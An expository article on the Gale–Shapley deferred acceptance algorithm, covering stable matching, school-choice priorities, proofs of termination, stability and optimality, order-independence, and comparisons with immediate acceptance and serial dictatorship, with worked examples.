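# Deferred acceptance as a model of sequential allocation

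## What problem does deferred acceptance solve?

Deferred acceptance is a procedure for deciding who gets what when price alone does not settle the question. It assigns resources, such as school seats, hospital posts or rooms, to agents, such as students, doctors or tenants. Agents claim resources in order of preference. The best-ranked agents to claim a resource so far hold it tentatively, and one of them loses their place when a better-ranked agent claims it. Rejected agents then claim the next resource on their lists. When no rejected agent wants to make another claim, the tentative assignments become final. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the procedure in 1962. Versions of it have since matched American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs and children in New York City and Boston to public schools, as the economist Alvin Roth recounts in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*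 (2007).

In an ordinary market, the price rises until only as many buyers remain as there are goods to sell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable matching* (2012) gives examples where this cannot happen: many schools are not allowed to charge tuition, and payment for transplant organs is ruled out on ethical grounds. Even where there is a price, it may not determine who gets what. Stanford University is expensive, but, as Roth observes in *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (2012), it does not raise its tuition to the point where just enough willing students remain. Many more people want to come than it can take, so admission depends on Stanford's choice as well as the applicant's.

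### The admissions problem of 1962

Gale (1921–2008) and Shapley (1923–2016) were American mathematicians who both took their doctorates at Princeton under Albert Tucker. LiCalzi (2022), in *Bipartite choices*, traces their joint work to a *New Yorker* article of September 1960 about the admissions office at Yale. Gale reduced the problem to colleges with one seat each, could not prove that a satisfactory solution always exists, and wrote to Shapley for help. Shapley received the letter at noon on 11 October 1960 and had sent back a proof by four o'clock. Their paper is seven pages long and contains almost no mathematical notation. Fifty years later, and four years after Gale's death, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012) awarded the Nobel prize in economics to Shapley, for the theory, and to Roth, who had shown how it applies to real markets and helped redesign several of them.

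*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) begins with a college that has a fixed number of seats and more applicants than it can admit. If it makes only as many offers as it has seats, some students will go elsewhere and leave seats empty, so it has to guess how many extra offers to make. Suppose it has 100 seats and makes 200 offers because it expects half of the students to accept. It will have 20 students too many if 60 per cent accept, and 20 empty seats if 40 per cent accept. To guess better, the college would need to know whether each applicant has applied elsewhere, how the applicant ranks those other colleges, and which of them will also make an offer. The other colleges' offers are especially hard to predict because those colleges are guessing too.

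Applicants have their own guesses to make. A college may ask them to list the other places they have applied to in order of preference, and an applicant may well suspect that admitting "you are my third choice" will hurt. Waiting lists bring a harder decision. Take an applicant who has an offer from one college and a place on the waiting list of another that they like better. Accepting the offer may mean giving up the better college, and holding out may mean ending up with neither. The applicant could also accept now and withdraw later if the better offer comes, but Gale and Shapley ask whether that is ethical, and it leaves the first college with a seat to fill late in the day. (Medical students looking for hospital jobs in 1945 were caught in the same way, as Roth recounts.)

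In all of these situations, somebody has to commit before the other participants have made their claims. Gale and Shapley proposed keeping every acceptance provisional until all the claims are in. They promised that this would remove the uncertainty and, given enough applicants, fill each college exactly to its quota. But a college could still fill its seats with the wrong people, so they needed a standard for judging assignments, which required a model.

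### The model

The model has a set of agents and a set of resources. Each resource has a capacity, the number of agents it can take, so a school with 100 seats is one resource with capacity 100. Each agent ranks the resources from best to worst, leaving out any they would refuse even if they got nothing instead. Each resource also has a ranking of the agents, which leaves out any it would reject even with capacity to spare. An agent and a resource are acceptable to each other if each is on the other's list. The rankings are strict, meaning they contain no ties. Gale and Shapley require an applicant who is indifferent between two colleges to put them in some order.

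A matching assigns each agent at most one resource, and assigns no resource more agents than its capacity allows. Roth writes μ for a matching and μ(i) for what agent i receives, with μ(i) = i when i receives nothing. This convention lets agents rank receiving nothing alongside the resources, so an unacceptable resource is one that an agent ranks below receiving nothing.

When a resource can accept more than one agent, its ranking of individuals does not determine which groups it prefers. Roth's standard assumption is that replacing one member of a group with a better-ranked agent always improves the group. This excludes, for instance, a hospital that wants a certain surgeon only if a certain anaesthetist comes too.

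A matching cannot always give everyone their first choice. Gale and Shapley show this with two applicants and two colleges that have one seat each. The first applicant prefers college A and the second prefers college B, but A prefers the second applicant and B prefers the first. Any matching that fills both seats gives both applicants their first choice and both colleges their second, or the reverse. Gale and Shapley favor the applicants because they believe colleges exist for students, though they admit that this principle is vague. Before applying it, they impose a more modest requirement.

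The requirement concerns pairs that a matching has kept apart. An agent i and a resource s form a blocking pair if i prefers s to μ(i), and s either has a free place and finds i acceptable or has given a place to somebody it ranks below i. A nurse who works at her second-choice hospital, while her first choice employs someone it ranks below her, forms a blocking pair with that first choice. A stable matching is one in which every match is acceptable to both parties and no blocking pair exists. In the example with colleges A and B, sending each applicant to their favourite is stable, since neither of them wants to move, however much the colleges might like them to. (Gale and Shapley's own definition mentions only the case where the agent would displace someone. The version with free places is the natural extension once seats and applicants differ in number.)

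Stability and efficiency are separate tests. A matching is Pareto efficient if no other matching makes some agent better off without making another agent worse off. If two tenants each hold the room that the other prefers, their matching is inefficient, because a swap would help both.

Strategy-proofness, by contrast, is a property of the rule that produces matchings. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misstating their preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *School Choice*, give the example of college dormitories, where a lottery puts the students in order and each in turn gets their favourite of the remaining rooms. A student who names a different room gets one they like less. But applicants have reason to misstate their preferences if a college marks them down for ranking it third, as in the case that worried Gale and Shapley.

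### First come, first served

An example with two agents and two resources shows what goes wrong when acceptance is final. Ana and Ben each want a place at North or South, which have one place each. Both prefer North. North ranks Ana above Ben, and South will take either. Ben happens to claim first.

| Event | Acceptance is final | Acceptance is tentative |
|---|---|---|
| Ben claims North | North accepts Ben for good | North holds Ben's claim |
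| Ana claims North | North is full and turns Ana away | North takes Ana's claim and drops Ben's |
| The rejected agent claims South | Ana gets South | Ben gets South |
| Blocking pair | Ana and North | None |

When acceptance is final, Ana ends up at South although she prefers North, and North ends up with Ben although it ranks Ana higher. Ana and North therefore form a blocking pair. When acceptance is tentative, Ana's later claim displaces Ben's earlier one, and the blocking pair disappears. Ben would still rather be at North, but North ranks Ana above him, so he and North don't form a blocking pair. Ana has her first choice, so she has no reason to move. Gale and Shapley proved that tentative acceptance leads to a stable matching for any number of agents and resources, whatever their rankings, a result they thought "not entirely obvious".

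The change makes Ben worse off. Both matchings are Pareto efficient if only the two agents count, since each gives North to one of the two people who want it, and no rearrangement could help one without hurting the other. Tentative acceptance gives North's place to Ana because North ranks her higher, instead of to Ben because he arrived earlier. Whether North's ranking is a better basis for the decision than arrival order depends on what the ranking means.

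### Preference and priority

Suppose North is a hospital and its ranking records which doctors it wants to employ. The blocking pair is then a practical threat, because Ana can telephone North and say she would like to come, and North can agree and let Ben go. Gale and Shapley call such a matching "unstable" because two of the parties have both the motive and the power to undo it. Roth concludes that a clearinghouse, a central body that collects rankings and computes the matching, should be designed so that participants cannot do better by making their own arrangements outside it. On this reading, stability is partly a prediction about behaviour, and it matters most where both sides can act. Roth counts New York City's high schools among such cases because the schools are active players and their principals may have preferences of their own over students.

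Now suppose that North is a public school and that it ranks Ana first because she lives within walking distance. The ranking is then a priority, meaning an order set by rule rather than by the school's own preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez describe schools in this setting as objects for students to "consume". State and local laws set the order, for example by favouring children who live nearby or who have a brother or sister at the school, and a lottery usually separates children who are otherwise alike. If Ana called North to ask for a seat, the school would have no preference for her to act on, and the district would probably not let it admit her anyway. The blocking pair still matters because it means that a seat Ana wanted went to someone with lower priority, which gives her a complaint that economists call justified envy.

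Envy of this kind does not undo a matching by itself, but it can lead to an appeal or a lawsuit. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez cite a Wisconsin case from 2000 in which a district refused a student a transfer for lack of space but admitted three others despite the same shortage. The court found the refusal arbitrary. The case concerned inconsistent rules rather than a matching procedure, but it shows the trouble a district can face when it cannot explain why one child got a seat and another did not.

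The two readings are mathematically equivalent. Whether a hospital director or a city ordinance ranked Ana above Ben, the list is the same, and the procedure removes blocking pairs either way. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez relied on this when they proposed deferred acceptance for public schools, treating priorities as if they were preferences. Roth agrees that the procedure can make sense even where no school would ever break a match. Boston, whose schools he describes as passive, adopted it in 2005–06 mainly because it lets families safely rank schools in their true order.

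The readings differ on whose interests count. A hospital is worse off if it loses a doctor it wanted, so an efficiency test for such a market should count the hospital's interests too. A school with mere priorities has no stake in the result, so the test counts only the students' interests. Respecting every priority can then leave students worse off, because two of them may want to trade seats when the trade would violate a third student's priority.

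The weight that third claim deserves is open to dispute. The strict view treats a higher priority as a right to the seat ahead of anyone lower on the list. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez also consider a milder view, on which a higher priority improves a student's chance of getting in, other things being equal, but does not entitle the student to go first. Students could then trade their priorities at different schools. *A Unified Theory of School Choice* (Doe, 2025) argues that a single school's list may contain priorities of both kinds. Boston ranked children first by whether they had a sibling at the school, then by whether they lived within walking distance. When the district considered a system with tradable priorities, its superintendent objected that some priorities, such as sibling priority, should not be traded away. Doe infers from his silence about walking distance that this priority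 might be tradable. His silence is weak evidence for that, particularly since he mentioned siblings only as an example. Still, the distinction is hard to deny where a lottery breaks the remaining ties. A child who loses a seat to someone with a worse lottery number has a weaker complaint than one who loses it despite having a sister at the school, but the definition of a blocking pair does not distinguish between the two cases.

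## How does the procedure work, and why is the result stable?

Gale and Shapley began with the case of one place per resource. They described it as men and women looking for spouses, which is why much of the literature uses the terms "proposal" and "stable marriage problem". In terms of claims, the procedure works as follows.

1. Every agent claims the first resource on their list.
2. Each resource rejects any agent it finds unacceptable. Of the others who have claimed it, it holds the one it ranks highest and rejects the rest.
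3. Every agent who has just been turned away claims the next resource on their list, if there is one.
4. Each resource compares the new claims with the one it already holds, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nobody makes a new claim. Each resource then accepts the agent it holds.

A stage is one round of claims and responses. If some lists contain ties, Roth breaks them before step 1. Any method works, such as alphabetical order or a lottery.

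The procedure compares agents claiming the same resource only by rank, so a claim made in the ninth stage counts as much as one made in the first. An agent who first tries for an unlikely resource and fails can still claim the next one on equal terms with agents who went there directly.

### Capacities and waiting lists

A resource with several places keeps a waiting list instead of holding a single claim. In the first stage, a college with q places puts its q best-ranked applicants on the list, or all the acceptable ones if there are fewer than q. In each later stage it pools the new applicants with those already on the list, keeps the best q and rejects the others. For example, if a college with three places has its second-, fifth- and ninth-ranked applicants on the list when its fourth- and seventh-ranked applicants arrive, it keeps the second, fourth and fifth and rejects the seventh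 and ninth. The procedure stops when every applicant is on a waiting list or has no colleges left to try, and each college then admits everyone on its list.

With ordinary waiting lists, colleges and applicants both have to guess, because applicants can be on several lists at once. Under deferred acceptance, each applicant is on only one list at a time, so a college with 100 places knows that everyone on its list will come. Applicants don't have to guess either, because they wait at the college they prefer and turn to another only if it rejects them.

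A matching problem with capacities can be reduced to one in which each firm has a single post. Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani, in *Two-Sided Markets*, replace a firm that has several posts with one copy for each post. Each copy ranks workers as the firm does, and each worker lists the copies consecutively in the firm's place. They prove that the stable matchings of the two versions correspond one to one, so the results that a stable matching exists, and that one is best for the workers, also apply when firms have several posts. Some results about the firms' interests hold only when each firm has one post.

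### An example that takes ten stages

Gale and Shapley gave the rankings below as an exercise for the reader and noted that the procedure takes ten rounds. There are four agents and four resources with one place each, and every possible match is acceptable to both sides.

| Agent | Ranks resources | Resource | Ranks agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | A, B, C, D | A | γ, δ, α, β |
| β | A, B, C, D | B | δ, α, β, γ |
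| γ | B, C, A, D | C | α, β, γ, δ |
| δ | C, A, B, D | D | δ, γ, α, β |

In the first stage, α and β both claim A. A ranks α higher and rejects β, which leads to all the other rejections.

| Stage | New claims | A holds | B holds | C holds | D holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α and β claim A, γ claims B, δ claims C | α | γ | δ | – | β |
| 2 | β claims B | α | β | δ | – | γ |
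| 3 | γ claims C | α | β | γ | – | δ |
| 4 | δ claims A | δ | β | γ | – | α |
| 5 | α claims B | δ | α | γ | – | β |
| 6 | β claims C | δ | α | β | – | γ |
| 7 | γ claims A | γ | α | β | – | δ |
| 8 | δ claims B | γ | δ | β | – | α |
| 9 | α claims C | γ | δ | α | – | β |
| 10 | β claims D | γ | δ | α | β | nobody |

From stage 2 to stage 9, each newcomer displaces one agent, who moves on and displaces another. The chain ends when β, rejected by A, B and C, claims D, which all four agents rank last. The final matching is α–C, β–D, γ–A and δ–B. Three agents get their third choice and β gets its fourth, while A, B and C each get the agent they rank first.

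### Two movements that never reverse

The columns of the table change in one direction only. A holds α, then δ, then γ, who are its third, second and first choices. B and C each climb from the bottom of their rankings to the top, one step at a time. Once a resource holds a claim it never goes back to being empty, and it never exchanges an agent for one it ranks lower. (A college with a waiting list likewise never shortens it, and once the list is full, every replacement is an improvement.)

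Meanwhile, each rejection permanently removes a resource from an agent's list, so the agent's next claim is always for one it ranks lower. β starts with four options and has one left by stage 10.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) describes the same two movements in a market where hospital departments make offers to medical students. The departments' expectations fall as they work down their lists, the students' satisfaction rises, and the procedure stops when the two are consistent. The Academy notes that this depends on nobody being able to withdraw an offer. Nobody can be allowed to withdraw a claim either. If α could withdraw from A after stage 1, A would be left with an empty place after already rejecting β, who wanted it.

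### Why it stops

The procedure must end because no agent claims the same resource twice and the number of resources is finite. Ishida (2026), in *A Reachable-State Operator Formulation of Deferred Acceptance*, expresses this by counting the claims made so far. The count rises by one with every claim and can never exceed the number of mutually acceptable agent-resource pairs. The argument therefore also holds when preference lists are incomplete or the numbers of agents and resources differ.

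A tighter limit applies when n agents face n resources with one place each and all the lists are complete, because at most one agent can be driven down to their last choice. Nipkow's *Gale-Shapley Verified* gives a formal proof of this, based on an exercise by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Suppose that n − 1 resources have rejected some agent. Each of those resources holds a different agent, so together they hold all the other n − 1 agents. The remaining resource must be free, and the procedure ends when the rejected agent claims it.

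So one agent may make n claims, but the others make at most n − 1 each. The total is at most

n + (n − 1)² = n² − n + 1.

The first stage uses n of these claims and every later stage uses at least one, so there are at most n² − 2n + 2 stages, the bound that Gale and Shapley gave. With four agents, the limits are 13 claims and 10 stages. The example reaches both, with β making four claims and the others making three each.

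*A Gale-Shapley View of Unique Stable Marriages* (Gokhale, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) constructs lists that send the agents round in a cycle and reach both limits for a market of any size. With 100 agents, that means 9,901 claims over 9,802 stages. Such lists have to be contrived, though. If the agents' lists are random, the expected number of claims grows only about as fast as n times the natural logarithm of n, which for 100 agents means hundreds of claims instead of thousands. A computer can easily handle even the worst case, but it would be hard for people making claims by letter or telephone.

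### Why the result is stable

Suppose that when the procedure ends, some agent i prefers a resource s to what they got. Agents work down their lists from the top, so i must have claimed s, and s must have rejected i. If s rejected i as unacceptable, the two cannot form a blocking pair. Otherwise, s was full of agents it ranked above i. Since then, s has replaced agents only with ones it ranks higher, so it is still full of agents it ranks above i, and the two cannot form a blocking pair in this case either.

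A resource that ends with a free place was never full, so it never rejected an acceptable agent, and no acceptable agent prefers it to their own outcome. Agents never claim unacceptable resources and resources never hold unacceptable agents, so every match is acceptable to both sides. The result therefore meets every condition for a stable matching.

In the example, β fares worst, since it would prefer any of the other three resources to the one it has. But A is matched with γ, B with δ and C with α, and each ranks its current agent above β.

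Nipkow checked the proof by computer, using the proof assistant Isabelle, and found no earlier formally verified proof in the literature. His version relies on a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it doesn't need to refer to earlier steps. The condition is that if an agent prefers some resource to the one they are now trying for, that resource holds somebody it ranks above that agent. Once every agent has a place, this implies that there are no blocking pairs.

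Ishida proves stability only for procedures that begin with every resource empty, and points out that an arbitrary matching can be unstable even when the rules call for no further claims. If Ben already has North and Ana already has South in the earlier example, both have places, so no one makes a further claim. But Ana and North form a blocking pair, because Ana never had the chance to claim North.

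### Why no stable matching is better for any agent

There may be several stable matchings. Gale and Shapley wanted the one that suits the applicants best, and they showed that deferred acceptance finds it. Every applicant likes this matching at least as well as any other stable matching. They had thought it "far from clear" that such a matching would exist, since applicants compete for the same places and what is best for one might be bad for another.

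A resource is possible for an agent if at least one stable matching gives it to them. The proof shows that the procedure never turns an agent away from a resource that is possible for them.

Suppose a resource does reject an agent who has a place there in some stable matching, and consider the first such rejection, of agent i by resource s. Since some stable matching places i at s, i must be acceptable to s, so s can only have rejected i because it was full of agents it ranks higher. Each of those agents had already been rejected by every resource they prefer to s. Those rejections came earlier, so no stable matching places any of those agents at a resource they prefer to s.

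In the stable matching that gives i a place at s, i occupies one of the places, so at least one agent j who had filled s must be somewhere else or have nothing. Nothing that j likes better than s is possible for j, so j must have ended up with something worse. Since s ranks j above i, j and s form a blocking pair, which contradicts the matching's stability.

The first two stages of the example illustrate the argument. In stage 1, A rejects β in favour of α. If a stable matching gave A to β, α would not get A, their first choice, so α and A would form a blocking pair. A is therefore impossible for β. In stage 2, B rejects γ in favour of β. The only resource β prefers to B is A, which is impossible for β. If a stable matching gave B to γ, β would have to get C or D, so β and B would form a blocking pair. B is therefore impossible for γ. Each later rejection follows from the earlier ones in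 the same way.

Agents claim resources in order of preference, and an agent moves past a resource only if no stable matching would give it to them. The final matching is stable, so the resource where an agent stops is the best they could get in any stable matching. An agent who runs out of resources to claim gets nothing in any stable matching. Only one matching can be best for every agent in this sense, so the result is the same whether agents claim one at a time or all together.

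The agents' interests do not clash here because two agents can never have the same best possible resource when each resource has one place. Echenique and colleagues prove this directly. Suppose s is the best possible resource for both i and j, and s ranks j above i. Some stable matching gives s to i, and in that matching j has something worse. Then j and s form a blocking pair, which contradicts the matching's stability.

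"Best" still means best among stable matchings, which may not be very good for the agents. No agent in the ten-stage example gets a first or second choice, and the example has no other stable matching. Gokhale and colleagues prove that there is only one stable matching whenever the procedure uses the maximum number of claims. In such a case, all but one of the resources have received a claim from every agent, so each of them ends with the agent it ranks first. Suppose that another stable matching separated one of these resources from that agent. By the result just proved, the agent would get something worse. The agent and the resource would then prefer each other to their new partners, so they would form a blocking pair. These pairs therefore stay together in every stable matching, which leaves the last agent with the last resource.

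The three proofs rely on different properties of the procedure, which Ishida lists in a table that is useful for judging variants. Termination requires a finite number of possible claims and no repeats. Stability requires agents to try everything they prefer and resources to keep the best claim so far. Optimality also requires the argument about rejections. If a variant breaks one of these conditions, the corresponding proof fails, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

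### When resources make the offers

The procedure also works in reverse. Each resource offers its places to the agents it ranks highest, up to its capacity. Each agent holds the best acceptable offer and rejects the rest. When an agent rejects an offer, the resource offers that place to the next agent on its list. The process ends when every resource is full or has no agents left to ask. Gale and Shapley compare this to the "rush week" in which American fraternities bid for new members.

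A resource with several places may have to replace agents one by one. Echenique and colleagues give an example with three firms and four workers. Firm X has two posts, and firms Y and Z have one each. X and Y both rank the workers 1, 2, 3, 4, while Z ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4. Worker 1 likes Z best, then X, and worker 2 likes Y best, then X. Workers 3 and 4 like X best.

Firm X first makes offers to workers 1 and 2, firm Y to worker 1, and firm Z to worker 3. Worker 1 keeps X's offer and rejects Y, which then makes an offer to worker 2. Worker 2 prefers Y and drops X. X offers the vacant post to worker 3, who drops Z to take it. Z then makes an offer to worker 1, who drops X. X makes its last offer to worker 4, who accepts. X ends with the two workers it ranks lowest, but the matching is stable because workers 1 and 2, whom X would rather have, both prefer their current firms to X.

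When the resources make the offers and each has one place, the earlier proofs apply with the roles exchanged. The result is stable, and every resource ranks it at least as high as any other stable matching. The ten-stage example now takes four stages. A, B and C make offers to γ, δ and α, who never receive a better one. δ, γ and α reject D in turn before β accepts. The matching is the same as before because only one stable matching exists. When there are several, the two versions give different results, and the side that makes the claims or offers does better.

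## Does the order in which agents choose change the outcome?

Under deferred acceptance, the order in which agents claim does not change the outcome, as long as the rankings stay fixed. In Gale and Shapley's version, all agents without a place claim at the same time in each round. Outside a clearinghouse, claims tend to arrive one at a time, and even a computer has to process them in some order. Every order leads to the same matching, and even to the same set of claims. Order can matter when acceptance is final, as when Ben got North because he happened to claim first, or when a resource's ranking depends on who claimed it first.

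### One claim at a time

D. G. McVitie and L. B. Wilson published a version without rounds in *The stable marriage problem* (1971). *Fragile Stable Matchings* (Rudov, 2024) describes it as the same procedure with claims made one at a time in an arbitrary order. Any unplaced agent with a resource left to try may go next, and a rejected agent may rejoin the line at any position.

As Allison (1983) notes in *Stable Marriages by Coroutines*, the 1971 program was recursive. A rejected agent therefore claims again at once, before anyone new joins. This order is convenient for a programmer, but it does not affect the result.

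Gale and Shapley's rounds are one of the possible orders. *Strategic play in stable marriage problem* (2016) shows this by splitting simultaneous claims into single ones. If two agents claim different resources at the same moment, neither claim affects the other. If they claim the same resource, it keeps the agent it ranks higher, regardless of which claim is processed first. A round can therefore be replayed as a series of single claims, so anything true of every order of single claims is also true of rounds.

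To prove that the order doesn't matter, take two runs with the same lists but different orders. Suppose some claims in the first run never occur in the second, and let agent i's claim on resource s be the earliest of them.

Agent i's claim on s cannot be their first claim in the first run. If it were, s would be at the top of i's list, so i would have made no claim at all in the second run. That is impossible, because a run cannot stop while an agent without a place still has a resource to try. So in the first run i must have claimed some other resource t just before s, and t must have rejected i.

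If t rejected i as unacceptable in the first run, it does so in the second run too. Otherwise, t rejected i because it had enough better-ranked claimants to fill all its places. Those agents' claims on t, and i's own, came before i's claim on s, so they all occur in the second run too. There, t again has enough better-ranked claimants to fill every place, so it rejects i at some point. In either case, i then has no place and s is next on their list, so the second run cannot stop until i has claimed s. This contradicts the assumption that i never claims s in the second run.

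Every claim in the first run therefore occurs in the second. The converse follows by swapping the runs in the argument, so both runs contain the same claims. Each resource ends with the best acceptable agents who ever claimed it, up to its capacity, so the final matchings are also the same.

A course reading from the University of Washington gives a shorter proof, based on the fact that every run ends in the one agent-optimal stable matching. The set of claims is then also the same in every run, because each agent claims every resource from the top of their list down to the one they finally get. The longer proof is still useful because it does not rely on stability, and so it shows more plainly which features of the procedure make the order irrelevant. *Matching With Pre-Existing Binding Agreements* (Doe, 2024) uses the same kind of argument, based on the first rejection that differs between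 two orders, for a variant in which some workers already have jobs.

### The same nine claims in two orders

In *New algorithms for matching problems*, Lo and Wilson (2018) adapt an example from Gale and Shapley. (This is Mark Wilson, not the Wilson of 1971.) Each resource in the adapted example has one place.

| Agent | Ranks resources | Resource | Ranks agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
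| 2 | a, d, c, b | b | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 3 | b, a, c, d | c | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | d, b, c, a | d | 3, 2, 1, 4 |

In the runs below, agents join in the order 1-2-3-4 or 4-3-2-1, and a rejected agent claims again before the next one joins.

| Claim | Order 1-2-3-4 | Order 4-3-2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 claims a and holds it | 4 claims d and holds it |
| 2nd | 2 claims a, which keeps 1 | 3 claims b and holds it |
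| 3rd | 2 claims d and holds it | 2 claims a and holds it |
| 4th | 3 claims b and holds it | 1 claims a and displaces 2 |
| 5th | 4 claims d, which keeps 2 | 2 claims d and displaces 4 |
| 6th | 4 claims b and displaces 3 | 4 claims b and displaces 3 |
| 7th | 3 claims a and displaces 1 | 3 claims a and displaces 1 |
| 8th | 1 claims b, which keeps 4 | 1 claims b, which keeps 4 |
| 9th | 1 claims c and holds it | 1 claims c and holds it |

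Both runs take nine claims and end with 1–c, 2–d, 3–a and 4–b. In both, agent 1 claims a, b and c; agent 2 claims a and d; agent 3 claims b and a; and agent 4 claims d and b.

The order does change what happens to the agents before the final allocation. Each run contains five rejections, but only two in the first run take a place away from an agent who was holding it, compared with four in the second. Agent 4 holds d temporarily in the second run but never in the first. These differences don't matter if the procedure runs entirely inside a computer, but they might matter to people who have begun to plan around a tentative place.

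Theorists also use order-independence in proofs, since it lets them choose whichever order makes the proof easiest. *Tiered Random Matching Markets* (2020) bounds the number of claims that any one agent makes in a large random market by letting all the others finish before that agent starts. With high probability, the agent makes at most on the order of (ln n)² claims, where n is the number of agents. The bound holds for any order, because the order does not affect which claims occur.

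### When acceptance is final

Under immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism, a resource's acceptance of a claim is final. Suppose that agents with the lists above choose in the order 1-2-3-4, and each keeps trying until a resource accepts them. Agent 1 takes *a*. Agent 2 finds *a* taken and takes *d*. Agent 3 takes *b*, and agent 4 finds *d* and *b* taken and takes *c*. In the reverse order, agent 4 takes *d*, agent 3 takes *b*, agent 2 takes *a*, and agent 1 finds *a* and *b* taken and takes *c*.

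School districts that use immediate acceptance run it in rounds. All students apply to their first choice, each school admits the applicants with the highest priority up to its capacity, and rejected students apply to their second choice, which may already be full. In the example, a admits agent 1 over agent 2, while agents 3 and 4 get b and d without competition. Agent 2 then applies to d, which is full, and ends up at c.

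| Procedure | 1 gets | 2 gets | 3 gets | 4 gets | Blocking pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, any order | c | d | a | b | None |
| Final claims, 1-2-3-4 | a | d | b | c | 4 and b |
| Final claims, 4-3-2-1 | c | a | b | d | 1 and a, 1 and b |
| Final claims, in rounds | a | c | b | d | 2 and d |

Agent 2 gets a first, second or third choice depending only on the timing of the claims. In the two runs where agents claim one at a time, the resources' rankings have no effect, because a resource with one place goes to whoever claims it first. When agents claim in rounds, the rankings matter, but only among agents who claim in the same round. Resource d ranks agent 2 above agent 4 but goes to agent 4, because agent 2 claimed a in the first round. This is why families may gain by hiding their true first choice.

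When agents choose in the order 4-3-2-1 under immediate acceptance, three do better than under deferred acceptance and none does worse. Here, respecting the resources' rankings leaves three agents with less preferred resources, and immediate acceptance happens to avoid this. But when they choose in the order 1-2-3-4, agent 4 gets its third choice instead of the second choice it gets under deferred acceptance.

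### Serial dictatorship as a special case

In a serial dictatorship, as in the dormitory lottery, agents choose once each in a fixed order, and every choice is final. The two runs of immediate acceptance in which agents went one at a time were serial dictatorships, because each agent took its favorite of the remaining resources. An agent's failed tries only showed it which resources were already taken.

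Lo and Wilson prove that serial dictatorship, which seems to depend on the order of choice, is deferred acceptance with one priority list shared by all the resources. They argue by induction, but the result also follows from order-independence. Suppose that every resource ranks the agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the agents claim in that order. Later claimants rank lower everywhere, so they never displace earlier ones. Each agent works down their list to the best free resource and keeps it, as in serial dictatorship. Since the order of claims does not affect the outcome of deferred acceptance, every other order gives the same matching with the same priority list.

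In the example, reversing the order in which the agents choose does not change the matching. Suppose all four resources rank the agents 1, 2, 3, 4. Agents 4, 3 and 2 first claim d, b and a, respectively. Agent 1 then claims a, displacing agent 2, and agent 2 claims d, displacing agent 4. Agent 4 tries b but is rejected because b ranks agent 3 higher, so agent 4 claims c. The matching is 1–a, 2–d, 3–b and 4–c, as it was when agent 1 chose first.

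Two mechanisms can give agent 1 the first pick. A serial dictatorship has agent 1 choose first and makes every choice final, while deferred acceptance puts agent 1 at the top of every priority list and lets agents claim places whenever they like. Deferred acceptance requires no control over timing, which may be useful where applicants cannot all appear on schedule, but everyone must treat their places as provisional until the end.

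The rule favours agents near the top of the choosing order however it is run, and *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) calculates by how much. Suppose there are n agents and n resources, and all preference lists are random. The first agent always gets their first choice. The last agent takes whatever remains, which is equally likely to be any item on their list. The last agent's chance of getting one of their top k choices is therefore k/n, which is 1 − k/n lower than the first agent's. If scores fall in equal steps from 1 for a first choice to 0 for a last choice, the first agent scores 1 and the last averages 1/2.

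Immediate acceptance in rounds, with one shared list to settle ties, gives the agent at the bottom of the list a better chance of getting their first choice than a serial dictatorship does. They get it whenever nobody else ranks the same resource first, which happens about 37 per cent of the time in a large market. Under a serial dictatorship with 100 agents, their chance would be one in a hundred.

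A lottery for the order evens out these chances beforehand, but not the outcomes. Where the resources have their own priority lists, a serial dictatorship overrides them and usually leaves some agents with justified envy, but the planner can choose the order to limit this. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) looks for the order that causes the fewest cases of justified envy on average, assuming the planner knows how preferences are distributed but sets the order without using anyone's actual preferences. The best order is a weighted Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with the priority lists over as few pairs of agents as possible, with some priorities counting more than others.

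In the example, three of the four resources rank agent 4 above agent 1, and three rank agent 4 above agent 3. The resources split evenly on every other pair. With equal weights, any order that puts agent 4 ahead of agents 1 and 3 is therefore a best compromise, including 4-3-2-1. But on these lists 4-3-2-1 produces two blocking pairs and 1-2-3-4 produces only one, so an order that is best on average can do worse in a given case.

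### When the claims themselves create the rankings

Lo and Wilson go on to drop fixed rankings. Many resources, such as the presents at a party, have no preferences over agents and no priority list. Something still has to decide between two claimants, and Lo and Wilson let the sequence of claims do it. Three choices define a rule:

- A resource can always keep the first claimant, or always yield to the newest.
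- A displaced or rejected agent can go to the front of the line and claim again at once, or go to the back and wait.
- A resource's record of past claims can be permanent, or the procedure can wipe all the records from time to time and let agents try again where they failed.

The combinations give eight rules, and Lo and Wilson run them all on the same preference lists. Agents 1, 2 and 3 rank the resources a, b, c, d, and agent 4 ranks them b, a, c, d. The agents start in line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

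| Record | Resource keeps | Loser goes to | 1 gets | 2 gets | 3 gets | 4 gets | Also known as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | First claimant | Front | a | b | c | d | Serial dictatorship |
| Permanent | First claimant | Back | a | c | d | b | Immediate acceptance in rounds |
| Permanent | Newest claimant | Front | d | c | a | b | – |
| Permanent | Newest claimant | Back | d | c | b | a | – |
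| Temporary | First claimant | Front | d | a | c | b | Iterative dictatorship |
| Temporary | First claimant | Back | c | d | a | b | – |
| Temporary | Newest claimant | Front | b | a | d | c | Close to the party game Yankee Swap |
| Temporary | Newest claimant | Back | a | b | d | c | – |

The eight rules give eight different matchings, and agent 1 can get anything from its first choice to its last. The sixth row differs from Lo and Wilson's table, which has the same matching there as in the last row. Their step-by-step run for the rule in the sixth row finishes after 20 claims with the matching shown here, and the lines printed after that point repeat the end of a different run.

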